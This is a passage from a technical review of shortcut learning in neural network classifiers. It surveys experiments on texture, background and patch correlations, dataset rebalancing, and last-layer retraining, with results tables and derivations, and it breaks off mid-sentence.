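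A model may rely on an attribute that usually matches the label even when it can read, without error, one that always does. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples of 300 numbers each. One number always equalled the label. Another was ten times as large and had the label's sign 90% of the time, and the remaining 298 were noise. They trained the model until its loss was around $10^{-9}$, then tested it on examples where the large number matched the label only 10% of the time. Its accuracy was below 40% overall, with about 90% on examples where the large number matched and about 30% where it didn't.

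When a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent with the usual loss moves towards the smallest weights that classify every training example correctly by a fixed margin. A weight of 0.1 on the large shortcut number contributes as much as a weight of 1 on the perfect number. Relying on the shortcut leaves about 100 mismatched examples, which the model can fit using their individual noise. Puli and colleagues prove that using the shortcut and the noise together can need smaller weights overall than any solution that relies more on the perfect number. Their proof requires a small mismatched group, many noise dimensions and a large enough shortcut number, so a strong correlation alone does not meet the theorem's conditions.

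A model can memorise noise only if it sees the same examples repeatedly. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on a continuous supply of new examples, each a string of $+1$s and $-1$s. The core attribute was a function of some positions in the string and always gave the label. The spurious attribute was a simpler function of other positions. Even when the two matched 99% of the time, the networks eventually learned the core function perfectly. Training can reach the ideal solution, but it may take much more data than anyone has.

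### Raising the match probability

Park and colleagues propose that networks rely on a simple attribute when it predicts the label too reliably while the network is forming its decision rule. They accept that architecture and pretraining also matter. To test the idea, they gave each class its own texture and varied the probability that an image's texture matched its class. They then tested each classifier on images where the texture and object matched, images where they conflicted, and images where one of the two was suppressed.

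In one set of experiments, Park and colleagues used frozen encoders, which are networks or other fixed procedures that turn an image into a list of numbers. For handwritten digits they used ten encoders, ranging from raw pixels and two untrained networks to large pretrained models such as DINOv2 and OpenCLIP. They fitted a linear classifier to each encoder's output and varied the match probability only in the images used to fit it. They repeated this with seven encoders on CIFAR-10, overlaying a texture on each photograph. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, they trained all the weights of a small convolutional network and a ResNet18.

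In the table, "object" is the percentage of conflict images that the classifier labeled with the correct object or digit, and "texture" is the percentage it labeled with the texture's class. The figures are averages over the networks or encoders.

| Match probability | Digits, frozen: object | Digits, frozen: texture | CIFAR-10, frozen: object | CIFAR-10, frozen: texture | CIFAR-10, fully trained: object | CIFAR-10, fully trained: texture |
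|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (chance) | 58.9 | 5.1 | 56.9 | 4.9 | 30.5 | 6.8 |
| 0.25 | 56.8 | 9.0 | 55.2 | 9.9 | 24.3 | 29.0 |
| 0.50 | 50.5 | 17.4 | 50.8 | 18.3 | 15.4 | 55.8 |
| 0.75 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 44.9 | 29.3 | 8.8 | 74.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 97.5 | 11.4 | 85.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

When the match probability was at chance, the classifiers named the texture's class about as often as random mistakes would produce. For the digits, for example, 41.1% of answers were wrong, which comes to 4.6% per class if spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. As the match probability rose, every classifier type followed texture more and the object less, while accuracy on matched images rose from 61.7% to 98.7% for digits and from 57.9% to 100% for the frozen CIFAR-10 encoders. A developer who looked only at matched images would have chosen the classifier that did worst on conflict images.

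The fully trained networks switched to relying on texture at a much lower match probability than the classifiers on frozen encoders. The ideal weights may explain why. When object and texture disagree, an ideal learner follows whichever it can use more accurately. The fully trained networks recognised only 30.5% of objects when texture was no help, so they should have switched at a match probability of about 0.3, and they switched near 0.25. The classifiers on frozen encoders reached object accuracies of nearly 60%, so they should have switched at about 0.6, but they switched somewhere between 0.75 and 1.

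This comparison is rough because it treats every image as equally hard and averages over encoders of very different quality. An ideal learner would also trust the object more in clear pictures than in ambiguous ones, so its average should change gradually, as the averages in the table do. Still, the comparison suggests that the match probability has to be compared with how well the network can recognise the object. Similarly, Park and colleagues found that when texture was uninformative, accuracy on conflict images across their ten digit encoders depended largely on how easily a linear decoder could recover shape.

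Even at a match probability of 1, the classifiers on frozen CIFAR-10 encoders learned something about the objects. They identified the object in 35.6% of images without the texture, but in only 11.4% of conflict images, where the texture usually outweighed what they had learned. Classifiers fitted with the match probability at chance identified the object in 65.9% of images without the texture.

The textures affected the classifier even when their colours did not differ by class. In a smaller test with four classes, Park and colleagues made all the textures grey. Accuracy on conflict images fell from 81.4% at a match probability of 0.25 to 2.6% at a match probability of 1. Giving each image a random palette produced nearly the same results.

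### Degraded images and later training

Some researchers have suggested that early blindness changes how much people rely on visual evidence later. Park and colleagues asked the analogous question about networks, which is whether poor early images make them more robust. To test this, they included a condition in which the images were degraded but the texture still predicted the label perfectly.

Degrading the images barely helped. On conflict images, classifiers fitted to degraded digits classified the digit correctly 3.8% of the time and predicted the class matching the texture 79.6% of the time. For the frozen CIFAR-10 encoders, the figures were 5.6% and 77.3%, and the fully trained networks classified no objects correctly. When the researchers removed the texture from the CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 12.9%, lower than after fitting on clear images with equally predictive textures.

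This condition also helps to show that a low match probability makes classifiers rely less on texture, rather than just learn less of everything. Classifiers fitted at a low match probability do score worse on matched images. But with one pretrained vision transformer, the classifier fitted at a match probability of 0.5 and the one fitted to degraded images had almost the same accuracy on matched images, 89.4% and 89.1%. On conflict images, the classifier fitted at 0.5 named the object 72.5% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the one fitted to degraded images.

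The benefit of a weak correlation disappeared when Park and colleagues trained the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks further on images in which texture strongly predicted the label. Before this stage, networks that had started at a match probability of 0.10 classified 30.5% of objects correctly on conflict images. After one pass through the new images, they classified 4.7% correctly and followed texture 82.7% of the time. After 48 passes, all the networks followed texture every time, regardless of their initial training.

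More of the benefit remained with digits. A small convolutional network first trained at a match probability of 0.25, then for one pass on strongly correlated digits, still classified 63.3% of digits correctly in conflict images. The same kind of network first trained at 0.75 classified 12.5% correctly. The digit network was much better at its task than the CIFAR-10 networks were at theirs, so perhaps a network that already recognises the object well has less to gain from the texture. Park and colleagues did not test this explanation. They conclude that developers must control the correlation throughout training.

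### A patch on some of the dogs

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, varied a different form of correlation. They used three CIFAR-10 classes (dogs, ships and automobiles) and put a coloured square in the lower-right corner of some of the dog pictures. They trained a small convolutional network from scratch for each of 17 proportions of dog pictures with the square, from none to all. They tested each network on ordinary dogs and on ships with the square.

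The networks soon began to misclassify patched ships as dogs. They continued to recognise dogs without the patch until nearly every dog in the training set had one.

An ideal learner would show the same asymmetry. Let $q$ be the fraction of training dogs with the patch. No ship or automobile has the patch, so its presence identifies a dog with certainty at any $q$ above zero. Its absence multiplies the odds of a dog by $1-q$, which halves them at $q=0.5$ but divides them by 20 at $q=0.95$. Visible evidence of a dog can easily outweigh a factor of 2, but a factor of 20 is harder to overcome. A full description of a correlation therefore includes both how much the attribute's presence reveals and how much its absence does, rather than a single number such as the percentage of dogs with a patch.

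The experiment clearly shows that correlation affects how much the network relies on the patch. But it used only one kind of patch and one small network, so it can't show how this effect compares with the effect of making the patch fainter or more complicated.

### Breaking the correlation in the data

If the training correlation causes the reliance, the obvious remedy is to remove that correlation from the data. Developers can collect images of missing combinations, such as cows on beaches. They can also discard some images of common combinations or give rare ones more weight. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes this kind of rebalancing as the main approach to shortcuts, but notes that it often requires knowing exactly which correlation will change. Knowing this is impractical when a dataset may contain many such correlations.

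In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when developers fix only one of two shortcuts. Each picture in their UrbanCars dataset shows a car pasted onto a background next to another object. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other. For example, an urban car usually appears in an alley beside a fire hydrant. Only 0.25% of cars have both an unusual background and an unusual object.

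One of the methods Li and colleagues tested, SUBG, discards images until every labelled group is the same size. They report how far accuracy drops when each shortcut points to the wrong class. The figures below are the overall accuracy minus these drops.

| Training set | Overall, as in training (%) | Only background wrong (%) | Only object wrong (%) | Both wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
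| Balanced for the object | 93.1 | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
| Balanced for the background | 92.6 | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| Balanced for both | 71.1 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 |

Balancing the object in the training set removed the network's reliance on it, but the drop in accuracy on images with an unusual background grew from about 15 points to 60. Li and colleagues conclude that reducing one shortcut amplifies the other. But part of the increase may come from reliance on the background that was already there. A network trained on unbalanced data can still use the object to get the right answer when the background is typical of the wrong class. Once it stops using the object, the background's effect shows up in its accuracy.

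This can't easily explain the whole change. If the network had stopped using the object and nothing else had changed, accuracy with a wrong background should have been well inside the range from 28.4% to 82.3%. Instead it fell to 32.9%, so the network must have come to rely more on the background or become worse at recognising the cars. The smaller training set may have contributed, since balancing one shortcut this way keeps only about 10% of the images. However, group DRO, which keeps all the images and gives more weight to the groups with the worst results, also doubled the drop for an unusual background, to 31.4 points.

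Balancing both shortcuts removed most of the reliance on each, but overall accuracy fell to 71.1%. Balancing cuts every group to the size of the rarest, which leaves about 1% of the images. Each additional shortcut makes the rarest combination rarer, so this approach quickly runs out of images.

Developers also have to notice a shortcut before they can balance it in the training data. Li and colleagues found that many training pictures of cartons in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to all the test pictures, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

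Other remedies leave the original correlation in place. Li and colleagues trained several final layers on top of one network, each on images altered in a different way, such as by swapping backgrounds. Another classifier estimates which kind of altered image a new image most resembles and weights the final layers' outputs accordingly. On UrbanCars, this gave 96.7% accuracy overall, with a drop of only 5.9 points when both shortcuts were misleading. The method requires knowing what kinds of shortcut to expect, but not which images contain them.

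Puli and colleagues instead changed the loss function so that it does not reward a network for being much more confident on some training examples than on others. They proved that, in their linear task with more examples than dimensions, a model with equal margins on all examples relies only on the perfect attribute. The new losses also reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks. Since the data stayed the same, the correlation can't be the only cause of that reliance.

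### Whether correlation is enough

When the match probability is 1, texture and object both predict the label perfectly, so an ideal learner would have no reason to favor either. Yet the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks followed texture on every conflict image. Correlation explains why the networks could use texture, but not why they used it instead of an equally predictive object. A natural explanation is that texture is easier to extract. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a similar result for a small two-layer network, where the core attribute is whether two inputs differ, which no linear rule can compute, and the spurious attribute is linear. The spurious attribute always dominates when the correlation is as strong as possible, but in this model it is also the simpler attribute.

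Park and colleagues varied the correlation in small steps but did not systematically vary how easy the textures were to extract. They came closest by changing the strength of the overlay on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The table shows how often classifiers on frozen encoders followed the texture in conflict images.

| Overlay strength | Match probability 0.10 | Match probability 0.75 | Match probability 1 |
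|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 3.3% | 18.9% | 60.3% |
| 0.25 | 4.3% | 24.9% | 78.6% |
| 0.35 | 4.9% | 29.3% | 85.5% |
| 0.50 | 5.6% | 34.3% | 90.3% |

Raising the match probability increased reliance on texture at every overlay strength, and increased it more when the overlay was stronger. A stronger overlay made almost no difference when the texture was uninformative, but increased reliance by 15 points at a match probability of 0.75 and by 30 points at 1.

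The sizes of these effects do not show that correlation matters more, because the match probability covered its whole range, from chance to certainty, while the overlay was always visible. A stronger overlay also hides more of the object. With an uninformative texture, accuracy on conflict images fell from 70.4% at the weakest overlay to 52.0% at the strongest, so some of the extra reliance on texture may come from objects being harder to see.

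The kind of network can matter as much as a large change in correlation. In the digit experiment with later training, Park and colleagues also tested a small network based on attention, the mechanism used in vision transformers. After training at a match probability of 1 throughout, this network named 48.0% of digits correctly on conflict images, while the convolutional network named 3.2% correctly. The convolutional network needed a much weaker initial correlation to do as well.

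Qiu and colleagues varied both how complicated the spurious attribute was and how often it matched the core one, then measured how long the network took to learn the core attribute. Stronger correlations and simpler spurious attributes both slowed this learning, although the correlation had little effect below a certain threshold. Even a spurious attribute nearly as complicated as the core one caused a delay. The inputs were strings of $+1$s and $-1$s, which allow precise control over complexity but differ greatly from photographs.

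The frozen encoders existed before Park and colleagues chose a match probability, so the results from them show only how a classifier uses information that is already available. The full-training experiments on CIFAR-10 address how a correlation affects what a network learns to represent, but they cover only two convolutional architectures and three random starting points for each condition.

Researchers may also find it hard to measure an attribute's ease of learning separately from its correlation with the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured the availability of a shortcut attribute on samples of training data while varying how well the attribute predicted the label. The measured availability rose with the correlation, so such a score partly reflects the correlation it should exclude. Measuring how well the attribute can be decoded from an untrained network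 avoids this problem, provided that the attributes are independent in the images used for decoding.

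## The view that both attributes are learned and the final layer favours one

A network that follows the background on most conflict images may still contain accurate information about the object. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue that ordinary training usually gives a network good representations of both the core attribute (here, the object) and the shortcut attribute (the background), and that the problem is mainly how the last layer weights them. They expect the core attribute to be recoverable if the training correlation is imperfect, or if the shortcut isn't drastically simpler than the core attribute. They accept that training can suppress a predictive attribute in some constructed datasets.

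### Birds on grey backgrounds

The Waterbirds training set has 4,795 images in four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. The two groups in which bird and background match contain 3,498 and 1,057 images, and the two mismatched groups contain only 184 and 56. Such small groups barely affect average accuracy, so researchers also report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest test accuracy in any group. A classifier that used only the background would have a worst-group accuracy of zero.

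Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and trained it further on versions of Waterbirds with different match probabilities. They tested it on birds against natural backgrounds and against plain grey.

| Training images | Worst group, natural backgrounds | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Match probability 0.5 | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Match probability 0.95 | 73.8% | 93.7% |
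| Match probability 1 | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Raising the match probability from 0.5 to 1 lowered accuracy by 53.5 points on natural backgrounds and by less than one point on grey ones. The networks kept their original last layers in this test, so they were already using the bird when the background was grey. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's class scores for a whole picture were roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. A strong background score could therefore outweigh a correct but weaker bird score.

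The network in the last row was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned the shortcut, yet it scored just 75.2% on natural backgrounds. Low worst-group accuracy can therefore come partly from unfamiliar clutter rather than entirely from the shortcut.

For a test without pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues joined pictures as Shah and colleagues had. The top half showed a handwritten zero or one. The bottom half, which defined the label, showed one of two other digits, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The top half matched the label 95%, 99% or 100% of the time. The researchers trained ResNet-20 networks on these pictures, then used balanced data to fit a linear decoder to the output of the last convolutional layer. They preferred this to blacking out the top half, because a black square might look more like a one, which has fewer white pixels than a zero.

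At 95% and 99% correlation, the decoder recovered the bottom half almost as well as a network trained on bottom halves alone. At 100%, the networks' own worst-group accuracy was zero, but the decoder still recovered the second digit and the clothing with high accuracy, though not the cars and trucks. These results are compatible with those of Shah and colleagues, who had tested only the networks' own predictions under perfect correlation.

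### Retraining the last layer

If information about the core attribute reaches the last layer, replacing that layer should be enough to make the network use it. Kirichenko and colleagues call their method deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the network normally on all the training images, including their correlations.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the other weights.
3. Take a separate set of images with known labels and shortcut attributes. Keep every image in the smallest group and randomly choose the same number from each other group.
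4. Fit a new last layer to the frozen network's output for these images, in the same way as a linear decoder for the label. Add a penalty on the total size of the new weights, which pushes unhelpful ones to zero.
5. Repeat the last two steps for ten random balanced samples and average the weights.

In the balanced samples, each background appears equally often with each kind of bird, so the background alone no longer helps predict the label.

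They also tested the method on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to tell blond people from others, and gender is the shortcut attribute because only about 1% of the images show blond men. The figures below are from 2022, and the averages weight each group by its share of the training data.

| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
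|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |

Average accuracy fell by about four points on each dataset, because the shortcut helps on images that resemble the training set. Group DRO, which needs group labels for all the training images, reached worst-group accuracies of 91.4% and 88.9%. Retraining needs group labels only for the smaller set, but it fits weights to that set, whereas group DRO uses it only to choose settings.

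In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used retraining to find out why group DRO works. If group DRO gave networks a better representation of birds, its advantage should remain after every network gets a new last layer. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After retraining, it was 91.1% with ordinary training and 90.0% with group DRO. Across four image datasets and two text datasets, none of the special training methods beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after the last layers were retrained. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that these methods work mainly by improving the last layer.

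### Later tests of the method

Some researchers had reported that retraining the final layer helped even when the new images were as unbalanced as the original training set. This was puzzling because a classifier can still do well on such images by using the shortcut. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected that training squeezes the images of each class towards a single point dominated by the largest groups, and that this doesn't happen to unseen images. Their measurements didn't support the idea. Retraining brought no improvement when the new images had exactly the same group balance as the training set, but better balance greatly improved worst-group accuracy.

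One study found that methods that seem to work without group labels often balance the groups indirectly. In CelebA, for example, blond people make up about 15% of the images, so giving the two hair-colour classes equal weight raises the share of blond men from 1% to about 3.3% without using gender labels. Another method gives extra weight to images on which a first network did badly, and these tend to come from small groups. Retraining with fully balanced groups still performed best.

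Qiu and colleagues, however, report a large gain from refitting the last layer on the original training images with a heavy penalty on the weights. Hill and colleagues used no explicit penalty, which might explain the difference.

The training mixture does not have to be exactly balanced either. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) modelled core and shortcut attributes that were equally easy to separate. For each of 117,649 training mixtures of four groups, they calculated the accuracy an ideal linear classifier would reach on balanced test data. The balanced mixture gave 92.1%, and a tenth of all the mixtures gave more than 91.8%.

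A shortage of images from small groups is a bigger problem. Balancing 1,000 images with the Waterbirds training proportions would leave about 12 per group, or 48 in total. If one group is empty, the method can't be used.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested retraining with very few images and strong correlations. Methods based on explanations of a network's decisions generally did better than retraining and group DRO. The most consistent of these methods edits images until the network's prediction changes, then asks a teacher (a person or an unbiased model) whether the true class has changed too. Edits that changed only the shortcut become new training images. Delzer and Bender also found that researchers couldn't reliably choose a method's settings with so few images from small groups. Retraining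 therefore works well when every group has enough labelled images, but is less dependable when some groups are tiny.

### Separate neurons for each attribute

Retraining the last layer can reduce the influence of a shortcut without losing the core attribute only if the two are separate enough in the activations that layer receives. According to *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), the main argument for this method is that ordinary training represents attributes well and independently.

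Qiu and colleagues looked for this separation in small networks with 100 hidden neurons. In one task, the core attribute was the product of ten positions in a string of $+1$s and $-1$s, and the spurious attribute was the product of four other positions. The two attributes matched 90% of the time. Late in training, one group of neurons had large weights on the spurious positions and another had large weights on the core positions. The first group kept its large weights as training continued, while the second developed them gradually. Retraining the last layer substantially reduced its weights on the first group relative to those on the second. Retraining helped most early in training, when the networks had learned little of the core attribute.

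Spurious neurons can persist even after a network has learned the core attribute. Qiu and colleagues explain this with a simplified network in which the core neurons always add $\gamma_c$ to the score for the correct answer. The spurious neurons add $\gamma_s$ when their attribute matches the label and subtract it otherwise. With match probability $p$, the average loss is

$$L=p\log\left(1+e^{-(\gamma_c+\gamma_s)}\right)+(1-p)\log\left(1+e^{-(\gamma_c-\gamma_s)}\right).$$

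Setting the derivative with respect to $\gamma_s$ to zero gives the best spurious contribution for a given $\gamma_c$:

$$\frac{p}{1+e^{\gamma_c+\gamma_s}}=\frac{1-p}{1+e^{\gamma_c-\gamma_s}}.$$

Before the network learns the core attribute, $\gamma_c=0$ and the solution is $\gamma_s=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the weight an ideal learner would give the spurious attribute on its own. When $\gamma_c$ is large, the 1s in the denominators are negligible and the solution approaches half that value. At a match probability of 0.95, the best spurious contribution therefore falls only from 2.94 to about 1.47, however confidently the network uses the core attribute. Its share of the total score shrinks as $\gamma_c$ grows, but removing it would still raise the loss. In balanced data, $p=0.5$ and the best value is zero, which is why retraining on such data reduces the weights from the spurious neurons.

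The remaining contribution matters when the core attribute is hard to see. A clear bird might contribute 10 to the correct score and a blurred one only 1. A conflicting background that subtracts 1.47 would change the answer for the blurred bird but not for the clear one.

In the experiments, the spurious attribute stayed decodable and its neurons kept large weights when the match probability was high. When the probability was about 0.6, both the decodability and the weights declined as the networks learned the core attribute. This may be because, according to the calculation, the spurious attribute can contribute at most 0.41 at that probability.

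The evidence for separate neurons is less direct in images. Qiu and colleagues fitted one last layer to the core attribute and another to the spurious one, and found that very few neurons had large weights in both. Neurons can easily specialise on the strings because the two attributes occupy different positions, whereas a triangle's shape and colour occupy the same pixels. The analysis of the simplified network also assumes the separation instead of explaining it, and Qiu and colleagues expect it to be difficult to prove that the two groups stay separate.

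### What a new last layer can't recover

The final layer can only use information that reaches it, and Hermann and Lampinen found that training can suppress one of two attributes that always match. Du (2023) measured how much accuracy retraining recovers in a related case in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*.

Du paired handwritten digits with photographs of automobiles, trucks, cats and dogs, and labelled each pair by what the photograph showed. One digit appeared only with automobiles and cats, and another only with trucks and dogs. The digit therefore reduced the possible answers from four to two, and the network needed the photograph only to tell a vehicle from an animal. Du then tested the network on every combination of digit and photograph. When a dog appeared with the digit that had accompanied cats, the network nearly always classified it as a cat.

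| Network | Correct class | Correctly vehicle or animal |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the digits | 49.24% | 96.83% |
| Same network with a retrained last layer | 68.12% | 97.55% |
| Trained on the photographs alone | 87.75% | 98.30% |

Retraining on images sampled the same way as the test images recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. The network still distinguished vehicles from animals, which it needed to predict the labels, but it represented the distinctions within each pair much less well because the digit already provided that information. Du suggests that intermediate layers may lose some of the core information, but the scores can't rule out that the network never extracted it.

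If later layers discard information, earlier ones may still contain it. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, fitted a new classifier to selected features from all layers of a network and reported significantly better worst-group accuracy on several standard datasets. So the last layer's input is not always the best place to look for the core attribute.

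### Tracing the error through the layers

Retraining the last layer can correct errors, but this does not show that the old last layer alone caused them. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tested this in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* by training some parts of a network on clean images, where the shortcut does not predict the label, and others on skewed images, where it nearly always matches the label. They trained the parts at the same time so that each could adapt to the others. The shortcuts were backgrounds in Waterbirds, gender in CelebA, and small digits blended into the corner of CIFAR-10 photographs.

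Let $E(b,l)$ be the error on clean test images when the body of the network learned from data $b$ and the last layer from data $l$, with $c$ for clean and $s$ for skewed. The shortcut causes an extra error of $E(s,s)-E(c,c)$. The share that a clean last layer removes is

$$\frac{E(s,s)-E(s,c)}{E(s,s)-E(c,c)},$$

and the share that a skewed last layer causes on top of a clean body is

$$\frac{E(c,s)-E(c,c)}{E(s,s)-E(c,c)}.$$

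The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, with match probabilities above 99% in the skewed data.

| Dataset | Error, all clean | Error, all skewed | Removed by a clean last layer | Caused by a skewed last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with digits | 4.3% | 25.3% | 76.1% | 0.1% |
| Waterbirds | 2.1% | 18.2% | 67.0% | 0.4% |
| CelebA | 5.9% | 19.4% | 80.2% | 6.2% |

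Across four architectures, a clean last layer removed between 67% and 88% of the extra error, which agrees well with the success of retraining. But a skewed last layer on clean earlier layers never caused more than 17.5% of the extra error, and usually caused almost none. So most of the error can be fixed in the last layer, but it arises only when the earlier layers also supply the shortcut in a form that the last layer can easily use. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shortcut learning is spread through the network, with earlier layers mostly encoding the shortcut and later ones mostly losing the core attribute.

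The networks encoded different shortcuts at different depths. They did about 60% of the encoding of gender in CelebA in the block just before the last layer, but most of the encoding of the digits in CIFAR-10 earlier in the network.

The last layer also accounted for a larger share of the extra error when the correlation was stronger. In a small vision transformer trained on the photographs with digits, Tsoy and Konstantinov skewed either 15 in 16 training images or 127 in 128. A clean last layer removed 63.7% of the extra error in the first case and 80.6% in the second. But the total extra error was much larger in the second case, so the part that a clean last layer couldn't remove grew from about 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points. The stronger correlation therefore increased both the bias in the last layer and the damage to the earlier layers.

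### What "learned" has to mean

A network's information about the core attribute may come from earlier training on other images. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by fitting last layers to pretrained networks that had never been trained on the correlated data. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when it had also been trained on Waterbirds. ConvNeXt, a larger network pretrained on a version of ImageNet that includes many of the same bird species, reached 94.0% without training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. A ResNet-50 trained from random weights was not competitive on Waterbirds.

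Most of the information about birds was therefore present before the networks saw any correlated images. Kirichenko and colleagues' Waterbirds results show that training with a strong shortcut preserved this information, but they are weak evidence that such training produces it. The CelebA results are better evidence, because training on CelebA improved the worst-group accuracy of every network that Izmailov and colleagues tested. Gender became harder to decode in many of these networks, even though it helped to predict hair colour.

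The claim that networks learn both attributes is easiest to defend if "learned" means that a linear decoder can recover the core attribute from the input to the last layer. A decoder can do this on the standard datasets with imperfect correlations, whether or not the information came from pretraining. A stricter definition requires that training on the correlated images made the attribute easier to decode. A network can fail to meet this definition even when the attribute can be decoded well above chance.

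"Learned" could also mean that the network's own answers use the attribute. The birds on grey backgrounds meet this standard even after training at a match probability of 1. At that match probability, the bottom half of the joined pictures doesn't meet it. A decoder could often recover the bottom half, but the networks followed the top half whenever the two conflicted.

A network can also learn some parts of an attribute better than others. By any of these standards, Du's network had learned to tell animals from vehicles, but even with a new last layer it could only partly tell cats from dogs.

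## Whether an easy attribute can beat a more reliable one

Nobody argues that ease of extraction alone, or correlation with the training labels alone, determines which attribute a network uses. The first two views disagree about how much less reliable an easier attribute can be before the network uses a harder one instead. To measure this, researchers pair an easy attribute with a harder one that predicts the label better. Shah and colleagues found that their networks kept using the single-cut number after it became slightly less reliable than the others. Other experiments vary the gap in reliability, the gap in ease, or both.

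### A linear rule against XOR

Hermann and Lampinen ran such a test on vectors rather than images. Each input was a string of 32 binary digits. The first 16 carried an attribute that a single linear layer can extract, and the other 16 carried the exclusive or (XOR) of two digits, which is 1 only when the digits differ. No linear rule can compute XOR, because neither digit alone gives any information about it.

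To make each example, they chose a label and generated the two halves separately, so that each half agreed with the label with a probability equal to its attribute's predictivity. They kept the XOR attribute's predictivity at 0.9 and varied the linear attribute's from 0.5 (chance) to 1. They trained a small fully connected network on 256 examples, then tested its reliance on each attribute using data in which the other attribute did not predict the label.

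When the linear attribute predicted the label poorly, the network relied on XOR. As the linear attribute became more predictive, the network used it more and XOR less. At a predictivity of 0.8, the network already relied more on the linear attribute, even though an ideal learner would still follow XOR whenever the two disagreed.

A shortage of data can't fully explain this, because the 256 examples contain plenty of evidence for the XOR rule. A learner that tried every pair of digits in the second half would have only 120 pairs to check. The right pair would agree with the label on about 230 examples, while a wrong pair would agree on about 128, give or take 8. Gradient descent, however, doesn't search through pairs.

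The network also failed to represent the attribute it neglected. A linear decoder could recover the linear attribute fairly well even when that attribute didn't predict the label, but it could recover XOR reliably only when the network was using it. Decoders with a hidden layer, which Hermann and Lampinen fitted to 2,048 examples, did only slightly better. Retraining the last layer would therefore have recovered little, unlike in the Waterbirds networks.

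The order in which networks learn the attributes offers a partial explanation. In one set of runs, the linear attribute had a predictivity of only 0.65. A decoder could recover it from the untrained networks about 75% of the time, but could recover XOR only at chance. The networks learned the linear attribute first. As they learned XOR, their reliance on the linear attribute fell but stayed above chance, and their accuracy on XOR stayed below 80%.

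### Setting predictivity and availability separately

XOR and a linear rule differ in kind, so this test can't show how much easier an attribute has to be to beat a more reliable one. Hermann and colleagues (2024) constructed data in which they could set each attribute's predictivity and availability numerically.

Each example starts with a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the shortcut attribute and $z_c$ for the core attribute. Both come from a normal distribution whose centre depends on the label:

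$$\begin{bmatrix}z_s\\z_c\end{bmatrix}\sim\mathcal N\left(\begin{bmatrix}y\mu_s\\y\mu_c\end{bmatrix},\begin{bmatrix}1&\sigma_{sc}\\\sigma_{sc}&1\end{bmatrix}\right).$$

The noise in each number has a variance of 1, and $\sigma_{sc}$ measures how far the two noises rise and fall together. The best guess from one number alone is its sign, which is right with probability

$$\rho=\tfrac12\left(1+\operatorname{erf}\left(\mu/\sqrt2\right)\right).$$

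This is the attribute's predictivity. A centre of $\mu=0$ gives 0.5, 1.036 gives 0.85 and 1.282 gives 0.90.

The network receives a list of 100 numbers instead of the hidden ones. For each attribute, the researchers pick a random direction $w$ of length 1 and multiply it by the hidden number and by an *amplification* $\alpha$. The input is the sum:

$$x=\alpha_s w_s z_s+\alpha_c w_c z_c.$$

Amplification makes an attribute larger in the input without changing how well it predicts the label. It stands for anything that repeats an attribute or gives it a wider range, such as covering more pixels. The second form of availability, *nesting*, passes an attribute's part of the input through a random network with a chosen number of layers. The trained network then has to undo these layers, so adding more makes the attribute harder to recover.

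Some use of the shortcut is correct here. The optimal classifier weights the hidden numbers for the shortcut and core attributes in the ratio $\mu_s-\sigma_{sc}\mu_c$ to $\mu_c-\sigma_{sc}\mu_s$. Hermann and colleagues mostly set $\sigma_{sc}$ to 0.6 and core predictivity to 0.9. With a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, the weights are 0.27 for the shortcut and 0.66 for the core attribute, which is about two and a half times as much. At a shortcut predictivity of about 0.78, the shortcut's weight falls to zero because it adds no information beyond the core attribute, even though the shortcut alone would still be right nearly four times in five.

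To measure reliance, they test a classifier on $n=900$ inputs, spaced evenly over a grid of values of $z_s$ and $z_c$, and calculate

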